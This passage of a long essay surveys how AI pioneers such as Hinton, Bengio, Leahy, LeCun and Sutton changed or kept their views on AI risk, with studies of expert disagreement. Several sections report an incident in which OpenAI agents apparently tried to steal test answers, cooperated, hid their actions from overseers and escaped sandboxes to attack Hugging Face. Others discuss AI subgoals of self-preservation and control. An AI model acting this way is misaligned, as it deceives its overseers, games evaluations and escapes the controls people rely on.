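Critics of Conjecture noticed the contrast. *The CEO has been inconsistent over time regarding his position on releasing LLMs* suggests, as a cynical interpretation, that Leahy favoured openness when EleutherAI's admirers rewarded it and secrecy when he worked among more cautious people. A kinder interpretation is that he tends to sound more certain than he is. After hearing from Conjecture, the critics added a paragraph crediting him with a willingness to change his mind about safety. We can't infer his motives from the dates alone. A person could also consistently publish copies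 of known models while hiding new ideas, since the leading companies would learn only from the new ideas.

After that, he became much stricter about the technology he had helped to spread. In March 2023 he signed the same open letter as Musk, calling for a six-month pause. He also dismissed the usual way of making chatbots behave, which is to train them on people's ratings of their answers. "We're putting a nice little mask on them with a smiley face," he said, and an unexpected prompt could still bring out the alien thing underneath. That November he attended the first AI Safety Summit and worked with the campaign group ControlAI to press governments to pause the building of AGI.

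In March 2026, Leahy announced that Conjecture was winding down and that he was becoming ControlAI's US director. ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* calls for a ban on developing superintelligence. In an August interview, Leahy said that a superintelligence would destroy any country that built it, so it made no difference who got there first (Ashby, 2026, *AI Whistleblower WARNS They Are Not Telling You What's Coming*). He described superintelligence as an adversary, not a weapon.

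His main example was the Hugging Face incident, in which he said OpenAI's system was trying to steal the answers to a test. That is far from proof that every superintelligence would destroy its makers. Hugging Face had held back its largest GPT-2 model in 2019, after discussing the ethics of releasing it.

In 2019 Leahy withheld a harmless model for the sake of a future norm, and by 2026 he was asking governments to enforce one. His fear had also changed. The 2019 argument was about people misusing a text generator, but he was now warning about a system that nobody could use because it would pursue its own ends.

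EleutherAI carried on without him. It described his departure as one of three cases in which its researchers had left to start their own organisations, not as a quarrel. Stella Biderman, who leads the group, has kept it committed to open research. In the summer of 2025 EleutherAI announced the Common Pile, a new public collection of training text, and a programme to bring newcomers into open AI research. It reviewed the programme in May 2026.

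Her side can point out that the published models caused no known catastrophe, and that outsiders can't check a company's safety claims without examining its models. Leahy's side can answer that this record covers only weak models, and that nobody can take back a strong one after publishing it. Someone could support both a ban on superintelligence and free access to a model like GPT-J, but they would have to say how capable a model can be before its makers should keep it private.

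## Why did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio change their minds in 2023?

GPT-2 and its copies learnt by backpropagation, a training method that Geoffrey Hinton helped develop in the 1980s. They also relied on attention, a technique from Yoshua Bengio's research group that lets a network pick out the parts of a text that matter most for predicting the next word. Hinton worked mainly at the University of Toronto and Bengio in Montreal. They shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, with Yann LeCun.

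Unlike Yudkowsky and Goertzel, whose designs never achieved much, Hinton and Bengio worked within mainstream science. They spent decades on neural networks, which most of their colleagues thought unpromising, and the method worked. In 2023 they both decided that it might soon become dangerously capable.

### What Hinton believed before

The journalist Robert Wright interviewed Hinton in 1983 and found an energetic champion of an unfashionable idea. In *I interviewed the ‘Godfather of AI’ in 1983*, Wright (2026) doubts that even Hinton saw then where the idea would lead. Rothman (2023), in *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He’s Built*, reports that when Hinton watched *The Terminator* in the 1980s, he was pleased that the world-destroying AI was a neural network, because it made the technology look promising. Rothman adds that Hinton thought his research might come to fruition a century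 later, after his death.

Hinton had thought about the danger before 2023. Raffi Khatchadourian's *The Doomsday Invention*, a 2015 *New Yorker* profile of Nick Bostrom, describes a conversation in which Hinton told Bostrom not to expect human-level AI before 2070. Hinton also said that political systems would use it to terrorise people. When Bostrom asked why he did the research, Hinton answered that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". He told Khatchadourian that less intelligent things don't have a good record of controlling more intelligent ones.

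Hinton already suspected before 2023 that a working AGI would be bad news. That year, he mainly changed his estimate of when it would arrive. He told the *New York Times* that he used to think machines smarter than people were "30 to 50 years or even longer away". Within days, he wrote on Twitter that he now predicted 5 to 20 years, "but without much confidence".

### Why a machine might learn better than a brain

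Hinton's technical reason for the change is about how digital machines learn. It goes like this:

1. A neural network stores what it knows in its weights, which set the strength of each connection. In backpropagation, the network makes a guess and the program compares it with the right answer. The program then works backwards through the layers to find how much each connection contributed to the error, and adjusts each one slightly.
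2. A digital computer does exactly the same calculation as any other computer running the same program. Engineers can therefore make a thousand identical copies of a network and give each copy different text to read.
3. Each copy works out how its own reading should change the weights. The copies average these changes, and all of them apply the average, so each copy learns from what the other 999 have read.
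4. Brains can't do this. Averaging works because connection number 5,000 does the same job in every copy, but no two brains have the same wiring, so the strengths of one person's connections would be useless to anybody else. People have to put what they know into words.

In symbols, if *w* is the current set of weights and *g*₁ to *g*ₙ are the error gradients that *n* copies have calculated, every copy moves to

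*w − η × (g₁ + … + gₙ) / n*

where *η* is a small number that sets the size of the step.

Digital networks can share what they learn far faster than people can. Bengio makes this argument in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, where he puts human speech at 39 bits a second. A network with a trillion weights of 16 bits each holds 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, which would take about 13,000 years to recite at that rate. A 400-gigabit-per-second link in a data centre can send them in 40 seconds. This comparison slightly overstates the machine's advantage, because one good sentence can save a listener years of trial and error. Still, in his abstract for the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture*, Hinton claims that digital copies share information millions of times more efficiently than people do.

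Engineers had been training copies of models in parallel for years before 2023. The new development was Hinton's change of opinion about backpropagation. MIT Sloan reports that he had long thought computer models were less powerful than the brain. He had assumed that the brain had a better way of learning, and that AI would improve as it became more like a brain.

A brain has about 100 trillion connections, and Hinton reckoned that large language models had a trillion at most. Yet GPT-4 seemed to hold hundreds of times more knowledge than any one person. He concluded that backpropagation was perhaps a better learning procedure than the brain's, because it packed more knowledge into fewer connections. He told *MIT Technology Review*, in an interview that Fortune (2023) quoted, that he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether machines would become more intelligent than people.

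GPT-4 stores more knowledge per connection than a brain does, but a brain learns more from each word, so whether backpropagation is better depends on the measure. A 20-year-old has heard and read perhaps a few hundred million words, while GPT-4 was trained on trillions. Hinton answered that the fair test is to teach something new to an already trained model, since adults don't start from nothing either, and that such a model learns new tasks very quickly. That is reasonable, but the model still needed all that text before it could learn so quickly.

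The sharing argument is stronger, because it holds even if backpropagation is the worse procedure. A thousand copies can make up for slow learning by reading more than any person has time to read. The argument applies less well to knowledge that takes a long time to collect, such as the results of a five-year drug trial, which extra copies would not shorten.

### Two jokes and a resignation

For years, Hinton had told people that it would be a long time before AI could explain why a joke was funny. In early 2023 he made up a joke and tried it on PaLM, a Google language model, which explained it clearly.

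Hinton had a similar experience with ChatGPT. Fox News had asked him for an interview, and he jokingly drafted the reply "Fox News is an oxy moron." According to Rothman, ChatGPT explained that he was calling Fox News fake, and when Hinton pointed out the space before "moron", it added that he was comparing the channel to the drug OxyContin. Hinton was astonished. The interview request was about AI, so he may already have gone public by then, in which case ChatGPT's explanation confirmed his change of mind rather than causing it. Noema traces the change to the release of GPT-4 that March.

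Hinton announced on 1 May 2023 that he had left Google, where he had worked part-time for a decade. CNN reported that he wanted to speak freely about the risks of AI and did not mean to criticise the company. He also said that, at 75, he was getting too old for detailed technical work. The next day he told the BBC, in remarks that Fortune (2023) repeated, that GPT-4 had far more knowledge than any person but reasoned less well. He expected its reasoning to improve quite fast at the current rate of progress.

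Hinton told the *New York Times* that part of him regretted his life's work. "I console myself with the normal excuse," he said, meaning that somebody else would have done it if he hadn't. The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic used the same premise to justify starting their companies, but Hinton was looking back on his career, and his calling it an excuse suggested that he didn't fully believe it.

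When Hinton won the Nobel Prize in Physics in October 2024, he described his regret more carefully. He distinguished guilt over something you knew was wrong from regret over something you would do again in the same circumstances, even though it may turn out badly. He said he felt only the second.

### From "not inconceivable" to 10% to 20%

In March 2023, CBS News asked Hinton how likely AI was to wipe out humanity. "It's not inconceivable. That's all I'll say," he replied, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The 'Godfather of A.I.' Now Warns of Its Dangers*. He later settled on 10%. Asked on BBC radio in December 2024 whether his view had changed, he said "Not really," then put the chance of extinction within 30 years at 10% to 20%. NDTV reported this as an increase.

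He gave the same range in June 2025, but by November 2026 he spoke only of "a significant chance" in an interview with Channel 4 News (Kennedy, 2026, *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*).

In the summer of 2024, Hinton said that his own estimate of the risk was above 50%, and that he gave the widely quoted range of 10% to 20% to allow for the opinions of people he respected who disagreed. Adjusting for their views is sensible when an estimate is uncertain. In a 2025 interview transcribed by The Singju Post, he said that nobody knows how to estimate these probabilities and called it extreme to be sure of either survival or doom.

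Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, said in September 2026 that all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong and that his figure of 10% to 20% was "not grounded on science". Huang sells the chips that AI runs on, but he is partly right, because no experiment or model produces that figure. In *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026), Hinton replied that he was pointing to a serious risk, not predicting anything specific, and that nobody would get on a bus with a 10% chance of crashing.

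Getting on that bus might make sense if staying behind meant death. I. J. Good thought in 1965 that humanity needed superintelligence to survive, and Yudkowsky thought so in 2000. Hinton expects great benefits from AI, especially in medicine, but he doesn't think survival depends on superintelligence, so the comparison works for anyone who agrees with him on that.

### Could AI care about people?

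Hinton fears that almost any goal will lead a capable AI to seek control, because control helps with nearly everything. Yudkowsky reached much the same conclusion in 2002. Hinton told a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025 that smart AI systems would soon develop two subgoals, staying alive and getting more control. *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models* (Rogelberg, 2025) reports his possible solution, which is for developers to give AI "maternal instincts".

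Hinton said the only case we know of in which a less intelligent party controls a more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother. He had mentioned the same exception to Khatchadourian ten years earlier and attributed it to biological hardwiring. By 2025 he was suggesting that engineers build similar hardwiring into AI.

He also argued that the instinct would last, because most AI mothers wouldn't want people to die and so wouldn't want to remove it. This reasoning is sound if the AI already has the right instinct, since it would judge a change to its goals by the goals it already has. But nobody knows how to install that instinct. Even after a very long time, natural selection has not produced an instinct that makes every mother care for her young.

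By the autumn of 2026 Hinton sounded less confident. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) describes an interview in which he imagined an AI told to reduce carbon dioxide. A moderately intelligent AI would get rid of people, he thought, but a really smart one would realise that people wanted less carbon dioxide so they could live in a better world. Greater intelligence might therefore make us safer if the AI's main concern was our well-being. "But at present, their main concern is not our well-being," he said. "Their main concern is to achieve whatever goal you give them."

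On 20 October Hinton told an audience in Tenerife that developers should build lasting concern for people into AI. According to EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People*, which relied on a report by the news agency EFE, he questioned whether this concern would survive in a system that could rewrite its own code. He had set that doubt aside in Las Vegas.

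Hinton has also become more willing to tell governments what to do. Unlike Musk and Leahy, he didn't sign the March 2023 pause letter. In September 2026 he briefed US senators and said afterwards that Congress might have only a year left to impose safety measures. On 13 October he and Bengio joined about 400 scientists in calling for a new international organisation to write rules for containing AI models capable of hacking and to record containment failures. By November, Kennedy counted him among those who want quick action to slow AI down.

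### Bengio looks for the failures

For his master's thesis in the 1980s, Bengio trained one of Hinton's networks to recognise spoken syllables. Hinton was an external reviewer and, as Bengio recalls in Scanlan's annotated version of Rothman's profile, wrote something like "This should not work." The network did work, and it took Bengio a few years to find out why.

Bengio published the fullest account of his change of mind in his August 2023 essay on psychology. In 2019, he had read the argument about losing control of AI in a draft of *Human Compatible*, a book by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. He understood the argument but still believed that AI research was on a good course. He thought human-level AI was decades to centuries away and would probably work so differently from current systems that nobody could design safety measures for it yet.

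When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, Bengio first looked for its failures and found some. Within a month or two, however, he was more impressed by its abilities than reassured by its flaws. He had not expected a machine to master language so soon. GPT-4 was then clearly better at slow, deliberate reasoning, which he calls "system 2" abilities, although its makers had probably changed little except the amount of computing and data.

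Bengio had argued in his papers that deep learning lacked some ingredient for reasoning, and for over two years he had been working on a method that might supply it. If making models larger was enough to close part of the gap in reasoning, and his method could close more of it, human-level AI might not be far off. He revised his estimate of the time until human-level AI from "decades to centuries" to 5 to 20 years, with 90% confidence. He signed the pause letter, read more about AI safety, and concluded that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable.

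Time says that Bengio had a "visceral" reaction to ChatGPT and needed all winter and much of the spring to adjust. In his own essay, he describes a slower beginning, in which he tested a chatbot as a sceptic. He wrote it within a year of the events, so his version is probably more accurate than most accounts of a change of mind. He also corrected a BBC headline that said he felt "lost" over his life's work, which he had never said.

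Bengio said that the change was painful, and he often mentions his family. In August 2023 he had a 20-month-old grandson and wrote that he couldn't ignore what might happen to him. He opened a TED talk in April 2025 with a story about his small son learning to read with lettered blocks (*Transcript of The Catastrophic Risks of AI*). Bengio rightly doesn't treat his grandson as evidence about AI. He had followed Russell's argument in 2019 without feeling that it applied to him, but in 2023 he felt that it did.

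### Why researchers look away

In the same essay, Bengio tries to explain why intelligent colleagues with similar values disagree so strongly about the danger. His first explanation is that most researchers want to see themselves as good people doing useful work. If they accept that the work could be hugely destructive, they have to question their role and their own worth, so it is easier to push the thought away or find a reassuring argument. Bengio says he did this himself for years, "somehow looking the other way".

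He adds confirmation bias, the habit of noticing evidence that supports what one already thinks, and self-serving bias. Taking a public position makes both worse. Someone known for a view must publicly admit a mistake to change it, and social media rewards people for fighting instead.

The last obstacle comes from good scientific habits. AI researchers can run experiments easily and expect data before they draw conclusions, but nobody has data on living with machines smarter than people. A cautious scientist avoids claiming more than the evidence supports, but a cautious decision-maker may prepare for something unproven. Bengio's example is from 1939, when the physicist Enrico Fermi gave a nuclear chain reaction about a 10% chance. Fermi thought the conservative thing was to play down the possibility, while his colleague Leo Szilard thought it was to assume the reaction would happen and take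 precautions.

These obstacles explain how a researcher could miss a real danger, but they would look the same if the danger weren't real. Biases can also favor believing in the danger, since thinking that your work might end the world makes the work seem very important. Yudkowsky noticed this temptation in himself in 2002. Bengio accepts that his own judgement is probably biased too and asks for humility from both sides. In his *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, also from 2023, he wrote that he would really like to be convinced that we need not worry.

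### LawZero and the Scientist AI

In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, to build a kind of AI that he thinks would be safe even if it became very capable. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, a paper he and his colleagues wrote that February, calls it Scientist AI and describes it as non-agentic, which means that it has no goals of its own and doesn't act in the world. It is meant to explain what it observes and answer questions, much as an ideal scientist with no interest in the outcome would.

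The design has two parts. The first proposes theories that could explain the data, and the second uses them to answer questions. The system doesn't pick a favourite theory. It gives each one a probability and averages over all of them:

*P(harm | action) = Σ P(harm | action, theory) × P(theory | data)*

This can serve as a guardrail around an ordinary AI agent. Before the agent acts, the Scientist AI estimates the chance that the action will do serious harm, and it blocks the action if the chance is above some limit. Suppose the risk is 0.1% under a theory with 90% probability and 30% under a theory with the other 10%. The weighted average is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 30%, or about 3.1%. A guardrail with a 1% limit would block the action, but a system that used only the likelier theory would allow it. In his 2023 essay, Bengio had recommended treating human disagreements the same way, by giving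 weight to every view that fits the facts.

People can turn a good predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action is most likely to achieve a goal and carrying out the answer. Training might also produce hidden goals in a system that is meant to have none. Companies want agents because agents can carry out tasks, so a guardrail helps only if companies install it and it can foresee consequences at least as well as the agent it guards.

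Bengio has nonetheless become more hopeful. In January 2026 he told *Fortune* that his optimism had risen "by a big margin" over the past year, because LawZero's research had persuaded him that people could build AI without hidden goals. His new optimism is about whether a technical solution exists, more than whether anyone will use it in time, and nine months later he signed the letter on containment.

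### Was fluent language good evidence?

The most serious criticism of Hinton and Bengio is that they reacted to how well the chatbots wrote. People readily see a mind behind fluent language, but a program trained on most of the internet can produce it without understanding the world, which it has never experienced. Bengio's first tests of ChatGPT did find incoherent answers, and LeCun, who knew the technology as well as they did, was not persuaded.

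How much the chatbots should have changed anyone's forecast depends on how surprising they would have been if human-level AI was still far away. Suppose someone in early 2022 gave a 10% chance to human-level AI within 20 years. Suppose also that chatbots as good as GPT-4 were 50% likely to appear by 2023 if human-level AI was that close, and 10% likely if it wasn't. Bayes' rule then raises the forecast from 10% to 36%. But if language is a separate skill that machines can master long before general intelligence, such chatbots might have been 40% likely even with human-level AI further away, and the forecast rises only to 12%.

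Hinton told Rothman, in answer to people who called chatbots "glorified autocomplete", that a program can't get really good at predicting the next word unless it understands what someone is saying. For example, a story might say that Ann puts a key in a drawer and leaves, Ben moves it to a shelf, and Ann comes back to look for it. To reliably predict that she will look in the drawer, a program has to keep track of what Ann believes as well as where the key is.

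Psychologists use stories like this to test whether children understand other people's beliefs. Wright reports that the psychologist Michal Kosinski found GPT-3 answered 40% of such questions correctly and GPT-4 95%, though nobody had designed either model to do so. But another psychologist, Tomer Ullman, found in 2023 that small changes to the stories, such as making a container transparent, could make a model released between the two answer wrongly. In early 2023 a careful person could have read this evidence either way.

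Bengio has a better answer, since he wasn't relying on fluency. He changed his estimate because reasoning had improved between ChatGPT and GPT-4 without any new principle that he could see. This was evidence against his own published view that something was missing, so it should have moved him more than fluent writing would.

Even so, neither answer is about harm. A machine that explains jokes or learns from a thousand copies of itself may be more capable, but that doesn't show what goals it will have. On the question of harm, both men relied on arguments they had known for years. They were right to take those arguments more seriously once the machines seemed close, but ChatGPT hadn't made them any stronger.

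Another complaint is that Bengio talks too much about the future. Futurism's *Fear and Loathing* quotes the writer Alex Reisner, who heard him warn of deceptive AI "three to 10 or 20 years" away and say little about fake videos or the chatbot mental-health crisis. Bengio's FAQ does mention present harms, such as discrimination and the concentration of power. The complaint is about priorities, so the later dangers could be real even if it is fair.

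### What has happened since

Hinton and Bengio were right that reasoning would improve quickly. In May 2023 Hinton credited GPT-4 with "simple reasoning", and three and a half years later AI has proved famous theorems. Companies improved reasoning partly by training models to write it out before answering, so Bengio may have been right that an ingredient was missing but wrong about how long it would take to find.

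AI agents have also begun to behave in ways that Hinton warned about. He told the *Guardian* in October 2026 that people had dismissed rogue agents talking to one another as science fiction, and that "it's all happened." The agents that attacked Hugging Face had cooperated and hidden their actions from their overseers. This supports his view that a system will develop its own subgoals while pursuing the goal people give it, but it doesn't show whether 10% to 20% is the right estimate of the chance of extinction.

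Hinton and Bengio's main forecast was that human-level AI would arrive 5 to 20 years from 2023, or between 2028 and 2043. Nobody has built it yet, so the forecast remains unresolved. Hinton thinks AI is close to developing its successors without human help. If that leads to human-level AI before August 2028, even Bengio's shortened forecast will have been too late.

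## What separates the builders who changed their minds from those who did not?

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun won the same prize for related work, and all three could try the same chatbots in early 2023. Hinton and Bengio concluded that AI might soon become dangerous but LeCun did not, and a difference in technical knowledge is unlikely to be the reason.

The table lists changes of mind in both directions. Dario Amodei isn't in it, because he feared AGI from the start and later changed his mind only about timing and strategy.

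| Who and when | Trigger | Speed | Belief that moved | What they did | Cost to them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, by 1998 | Own reasoning about rival countries | Up to 33 years | Harm; what to do | Wrote it in a biography hardly anyone read | None known |
| Yudkowsky, 2000–02 | Own reasoning | Two years | Harm | Put off writing the AI's code | His plan, and the respect of people who valued code |
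| MIRI, 2017–24 | Failed research, then the public reaction to ChatGPT | Several years | Chance of making AGI safe; what to do | Campaigned for a halt | Its main research project and some staff |
| Leahy, 2019 | Another person's argument | One week | What to do | Kept his copy of GPT-2 private | Suspicion that he was hiding a failure |
| Leahy, 2020–23 | Unclear | About three years | Harm | Left EleutherAI, later campaigned against the race to AGI | Accusations of inconsistency |
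| Clark, 2019–24 | Misuse came later and did less damage than he expected | Five years | Harm from models like GPT-2; what to do | Grew wary of pauses based on one forecast | A public admission of error |
| Hinton, 2023 | Surprising capability; own reasoning about how machines learn | Months | Timing | Left Google and warned the public | A part-time job |
| Bengio, 2022–23 | Surprising capability | Months | Timing; what to do | Signed the pause letter and turned to safety research | Distress over his life's work |
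| Bengio, 2025–26 | Own research | About a year | Harm (less likely) | Went on developing Scientist AI | None known |

Bengio's second change was to become more optimistic, as he told Fortune (2026). But in November 2026 he was still warning of danger in CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*.

The builders seem to have changed different beliefs for different reasons. Hinton and Bengio saw a machine do things they had thought were decades away, so they moved up their estimates of when AGI would arrive. Good and Yudkowsky had seen no such machine, and they revised their view of what a superintelligence would do to people.

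Other people's arguments rarely persuaded builders immediately. Leahy is the exception, though he changed his mind about how researchers should behave, not about the danger. Yudkowsky, Hinton and Bengio heard the main arguments more than a year before they acted on them. The arguments probably still mattered, since someone who has never heard why a superintelligence might be hard to control has less reason to be alarmed by a clever chatbot.

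Most of these people could change their minds without losing much. Hinton was close to retirement, Bengio was a professor who could choose a new subject, and Yudkowsky kept his institute. Nobody in the table gave up a company worth billions. The people who run such companies have kept building, which fits the idea that people are less likely to change their minds when they have a lot of money at stake. But they were already afraid when they started, so there may have been no change of mind for the money to prevent.

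Nine changes of mind among a few people can't show how common any trigger is, and most of the triggers are self-reported. We also chose these cases because someone changed their mind. Suppose ChatGPT astonished a thousand researchers and ten of them changed their minds about the danger. All ten would name ChatGPT as the reason, even though it equally astonished the 990 who didn't change theirs. To learn what made the difference, we also have to look at people who didn't change their minds.

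### LeCun: the sandboxes were leaky

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, founded and chairs AMI Labs. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, Forlini (2026) reports that LeCun isn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. The attack on Hugging Face didn't trouble him either. He said OpenAI's agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and blamed the company's "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them.

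He gave more of his reasoning in Seoul on 12 October 2026, according to the South Korean news site iNews24. He said AI improves gradually and in many separate fields, so a superhuman AI can't suddenly appear and take over. He thought that, outside mathematics and software, current AI only reproduces knowledge people have collected. He said developing AI would be safer than building jet aircraft, given proper safety standards, and he opposed slowing it down.

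LeCun is right that better sandboxes would have prevented the attack, but nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. His description fits rather well with what people who worry about alignment have long feared, a machine that pursues its assigned goal by means its makers never wanted. Engineers made jets safe by studying crashes, but that won't work for an accident that kills everyone. LeCun's remarks about the limits of current AI don't apply to the new kind he wants to build, which would understand the physical world and predict what to do next.

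*The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), MIRI's introduction to the subject, disputes the claim about gradual progress. It points out that AI took about a year to go from never having won a match against even the weakest Go professionals to never losing one to the best. Go is a single game with exact rules, so LeCun could still be right about general ability, but he would need to explain why it can't grow as quickly.

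### Sutton and Schmidhuber: successors

Richard Sutton helped create reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. Unlike LeCun, he expects machines to take over much of the power people now have. He told Patel in September 2025 that AI, or people enhanced by it, will inevitably succeed humanity:

1. No government or organisation speaks for all of humanity, and people don't agree on how to run the world.
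2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

Hinton could accept nearly all of this, and Patel accepted every step. Sutton differs from them in how he feels about the result. He ranks designed minds with stars, planets and life as one of the great stages of the universe, and says people can choose to see AIs as offspring and take pride in them. He thinks the present state of the world is "pretty bad", so he is open to change. In the abstract of his talk *The future of AI*, Sutton opposes centralised control based on fear and wants people to embrace AI with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

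Patel replied that kinship isn't enough. He said we would worry about handing power to the next generation if we knew they would be Nazis, even though they would still be human. He also said that a Russian tired of the tsar in the 1900s should have asked what kind of change was on offer. He suggested giving AIs good values, as parents try to with their children. Sutton asked whether there are any universal values, but he agreed that change should be voluntary.

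That is a bigger concession than it sounds, because none of the four steps makes the succession voluntary. To make it voluntary, someone would have to build AIs that accept a refusal from much weaker beings, and nobody yet knows how to do that reliably.

By 2026 Sutton had co-founded Oak Lab, a company to build agents that keep learning from their own experience. In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a podcast from the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, a host asked whether humans would become irrelevant if Oak Lab succeeded. "I don't think that's true at all," Sutton said. This isn't clearly a change of mind, because he may have meant that people can matter without being in charge. He had also talked to his hosts about investing that day, which may have made him less willing to dwell on the end of human rule.

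Jürgen Schmidhuber, a co-inventor of the LSTM, also expected AIs to have goals that partly conflict with ours. In *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, he put the chance of badly made AI wiping people out at "Low for the next few months". He thought competition for physical resources would determine which AIs spread, and that the survivors would define in hindsight which values were good.

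He was more reassuring in a 2017 interview with the consulting firm BCG. He expected superintelligent AIs to be interested mostly in one another, just as frogs are interested in other frogs and politicians in other politicians. He pointed out that people are smarter than ants but haven't killed them off, and said the world's ants still weigh about as much in total as its people.

This comparison is flawed because people kill ants whenever they build a road, without taking any interest in them. Ants also survive because they are tiny and extremely numerous. Large mammals are a closer match for us, and many died out after humans reached their continents.

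Fox News' *Does artificial intelligence pose threat to humanity?* quotes Schmidhuber's later remark that 95% of AI research is about making lives longer, healthier and easier. He added that people can use the same tools against bad actors, and that nuclear bombs worry him much more. This is a reasonable answer to fears about misuse, but it doesn't address AIs with goals of their own, which he had predicted.

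### Mechanize: it will happen anyway

At Epoch AI, Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett studied how fast AI was improving and what it might do to the economy. In 2025 they founded Mechanize. Besiroglu said he wanted a fully automated economy "as fast as possible" (*New York Times*, quoted in Tech Newsday's *San Francisco Firm Says It Out Loud*, 2025).

Mechanize's *The future of AI is already written* argues that physical constraints and economic incentives largely settle which technologies people develop, and in what order. It compares humanity to a stream running into a valley, and says that any barriers people put in its way "will only delay the inevitable".

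Drago replies in *Technocalvinism* that people can still speed up some technologies relative to others. This is often enough, since a defence is much more useful if it arrives before the weapon. Mechanize's argument also weakens the case for the company's own work. If nobody can change the course of technology, the company achieves nothing by hurrying. But if it can bring automation forward, other people can delay it, and even a few years would be valuable to anyone who thinks alignment needs more time. The founders have a stronger argument against those who hope to stop a technology forever.

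thezvi, in *You Better Mechanize*, disagreed strongly with many of Besiroglu and Erdil's arguments but thought they also made excellent points. Their move is a warning against assuming that anyone who looks hard at the evidence on AI progress will become more cautious.

### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 11 people who were concerned about AI risk and 11 sceptics, and gave them much more time to persuade one another than a podcast allows. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025) describes the results.

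The concerned participants were all experts in relevant subjects. They were recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and by people in the wider effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting competitions, and the other two were experts.

For eight weeks the participants read, wrote forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Everyone estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse that left fewer than a million people, or an economy smaller than $1 trillion a year, for a million years.

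| Group | Median estimate before | Median estimate after |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% |

Each group moved towards the other by a fifth of its own starting estimate, but the concerned group's estimate was still more than 160 times the sceptical group's. Little of even this small movement came from persuasion. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because politicians and the public had started paying attention after GPT-4 came out.

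The groups hadn't misunderstood each other, since each could summarise the other's arguments well. Part of their task from the start was to look for cruxes, meaning questions with an answer by 2030 that would change people's estimates for 2100. One of its illustrations is a concerned person who starts at 25% and thinks some event has a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, her estimate falls to 6.2%, and otherwise it rises to 29.7%. The average of the two, weighted by their chances, is

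*0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%*

It has to equal her starting estimate, because if she already expected to end up lower, she should lower that estimate now. A good crux would move her a long way in either direction.

The best crux for bringing the groups together was whether METR, then called ARC Evals, would find before 2030 that an AI could operate by itself in the outside world and avoid deactivation. For a typical pair of opponents 22.7 percentage points apart, learning the answer would close the gap by only about 1.2 points on average.

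Rosenberg and colleagues attribute much of the remaining disagreement to the two sides' different starting assumptions. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned participants started from what happened to other species when humans arrived. The two sides also differed on how long AI would take to far surpass people, how often it would develop lethal goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

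However, the median sceptic gave a 30% chance that AI would do severe harm, such as a large fall in population or well-being, within the next thousand years. The median in the concerned group was 40%. People who seem to disagree about whether AI is dangerous may disagree mostly about how soon it would do harm and whether that harm would extend to extinction.

Scholars who test a disagreement together also usually converge little. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, which covers such projects in general, about 34% of participants reported that somebody's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported that nobody's had, and 41% gave answers too complicated to classify.

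### Do AI researchers know the arguments?

Perhaps sceptical AI researchers have never encountered the case for worrying. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked for evidence of this by surveying 111 people with machine learning experience, about a tenth of the 1,090 he emailed.

He asked how well they knew certain AI safety terms. One was "instrumental convergence", the idea behind Hinton's fear that almost any goal will lead a capable AI to seek control. Only 21% knew it well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it.

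Field found two clusters of belief. Some respondents saw AI as a controllable tool, and tended to think that warnings of catastrophe are overstated and that we can always turn a misbehaving AI off. Others saw it as an agent that might develop drives of its own, and this group knew more safety terms. Among people familiar with "scalable oversight", keeping control of systems more capable than their overseers, 15% thought we could always turn an AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

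He suggests that unfamiliarity may explain some of the scepticism, but the link is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so familiarity with the term accounts for about 5% of the variation in the answers. Cause and effect could also run the other way, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a fellowship on AI safety.

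Field also ran an experiment. Each respondent read a passage by Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy or the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, or one from an ordinary *Wired* article that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but not enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people reached this part of the survey, and a few minutes of reading is a weak test of an argument that Bengio took four years to act on.

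Among the respondents, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% thought such risks were generally overstated. Those figures add up to 120%, so if the same people answered both questions, at least 20% thought the risks were overstated but still believed researchers should be concerned about them.

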